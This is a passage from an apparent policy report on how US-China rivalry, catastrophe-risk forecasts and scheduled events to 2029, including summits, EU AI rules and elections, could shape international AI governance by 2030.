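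Faster progress has the most mixed effect on the US-China core. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a series of games and finds that growing shared risks, such as misuse or loss of control, could create conditions for cooperation against the spread of dangerous AI. But larger gains from winning the race also make cheating more tempting. Fear of these risks helps cooperation only if both governments see the same danger early enough to develop ways of checking each other's compliance.

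If the forecasters are right, faster AI progress also raises the risk of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Some respondents thought smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before one on that scale happened.

A large lead could be the most dangerous case. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, once AI has automated most of the work of improving AI, the leader's advantage can only grow. A government that believed this about its rival would have little time to act. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends holding an exercise to explore when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and preparing to steal the technology if China develops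 it first. Chinese planners can read these recommendations and may well be considering the same steps.

But CNAS also doubts that AGI would bring dominance automatically, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and military power at a reasonable cost. That could take years, which would give the trailing country some time and some reason to bargain. The current gap between the United States and China is too small to test this argument. If it grew to two years, the United States would have much less reason to make concessions for an agreement with China.

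### The calendar to 2030

The first big test comes within weeks, with the Miami summit and the end of the trade truce. Trump and Xi still have to finish what Trump calls the "30-for-30" deal, in which each side would cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade. Guo Shan of Hutong Research asked CNA how the two sides could discuss a broader deal if they can't deliver on such a small amount of trade. If the trade talks fail, the AI dialogue could end too.

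| Date | Event | Path it could favor |
|---|---|---|
| 14–15 December 2026 | G20 summit in Miami | US-China core, if Trump and Xi agree on how the incident channel works |
| December 2026 | Congress considers the defense bill that contains the MATCH Act | Rival blocs, if it passes and China retaliates |
| 1 January 2027 | A new UN Secretary-General takes office | Overlapping bodies; a new institution, if he or she backs the Call for Control |
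| January 2027 | The new Congress convenes; the trade truce expires on the 10th | US-China core if the truce is extended, rival blocs if it collapses |
| 2027 | Britain chairs the G20 | Overlapping bodies; US-China core, if both accept a common incident report |
| 2027 | Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit | Overlapping bodies |
| May 2027 | Second UN Global Dialogue, in New York | Overlapping bodies |
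| From September 2027 | UN review of the Global Digital Compact | Overlapping bodies, or a new institution if a recent accident has changed governments' minds |
| Autumn 2027 | Expected congress of the Chinese Communist Party | US-China core, if Xi stays and still wants the dialogue |
| December 2027 | EU rules for high-risk uses of AI begin to apply | Overlapping bodies, with more European influence |
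| August 2028 | EU rules for AI in products such as medical devices begin to apply | Same |
| 2028 | Experts on autonomous weapons are due to recommend whether new rules should be binding | Overlapping bodies, especially if the majority writes a separate treaty |
| 7 November 2028 | US presidential election | Any of the four, depending on the winner's policy toward China and the UN |
| Early 2029 | The terms of the UN panel's 40 experts end | Overlapping bodies, if the General Assembly appoints successors |
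| Spring and early summer 2029 | Elections in India and for the European Parliament | Rival blocs, if either turns firmly toward one power |

The EU's deadlines are the most predictable events here, although the EU has already moved them once. The rules due to take effect mostly cover how people use AI, so they will strengthen Europe's role in a system of overlapping bodies but do little about the most capable models.

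The 2028 American presidential election could change AI governance more than any other scheduled event. Trump's successor could revive talks on binding rules, tighten the technology blockade, or let the dialogue lapse. If the new president proposed an institution on taking office in January 2029, governments would have 23 months to set it up by the end of 2030. They needed less time than that for the UN panel, but 27 months for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank.
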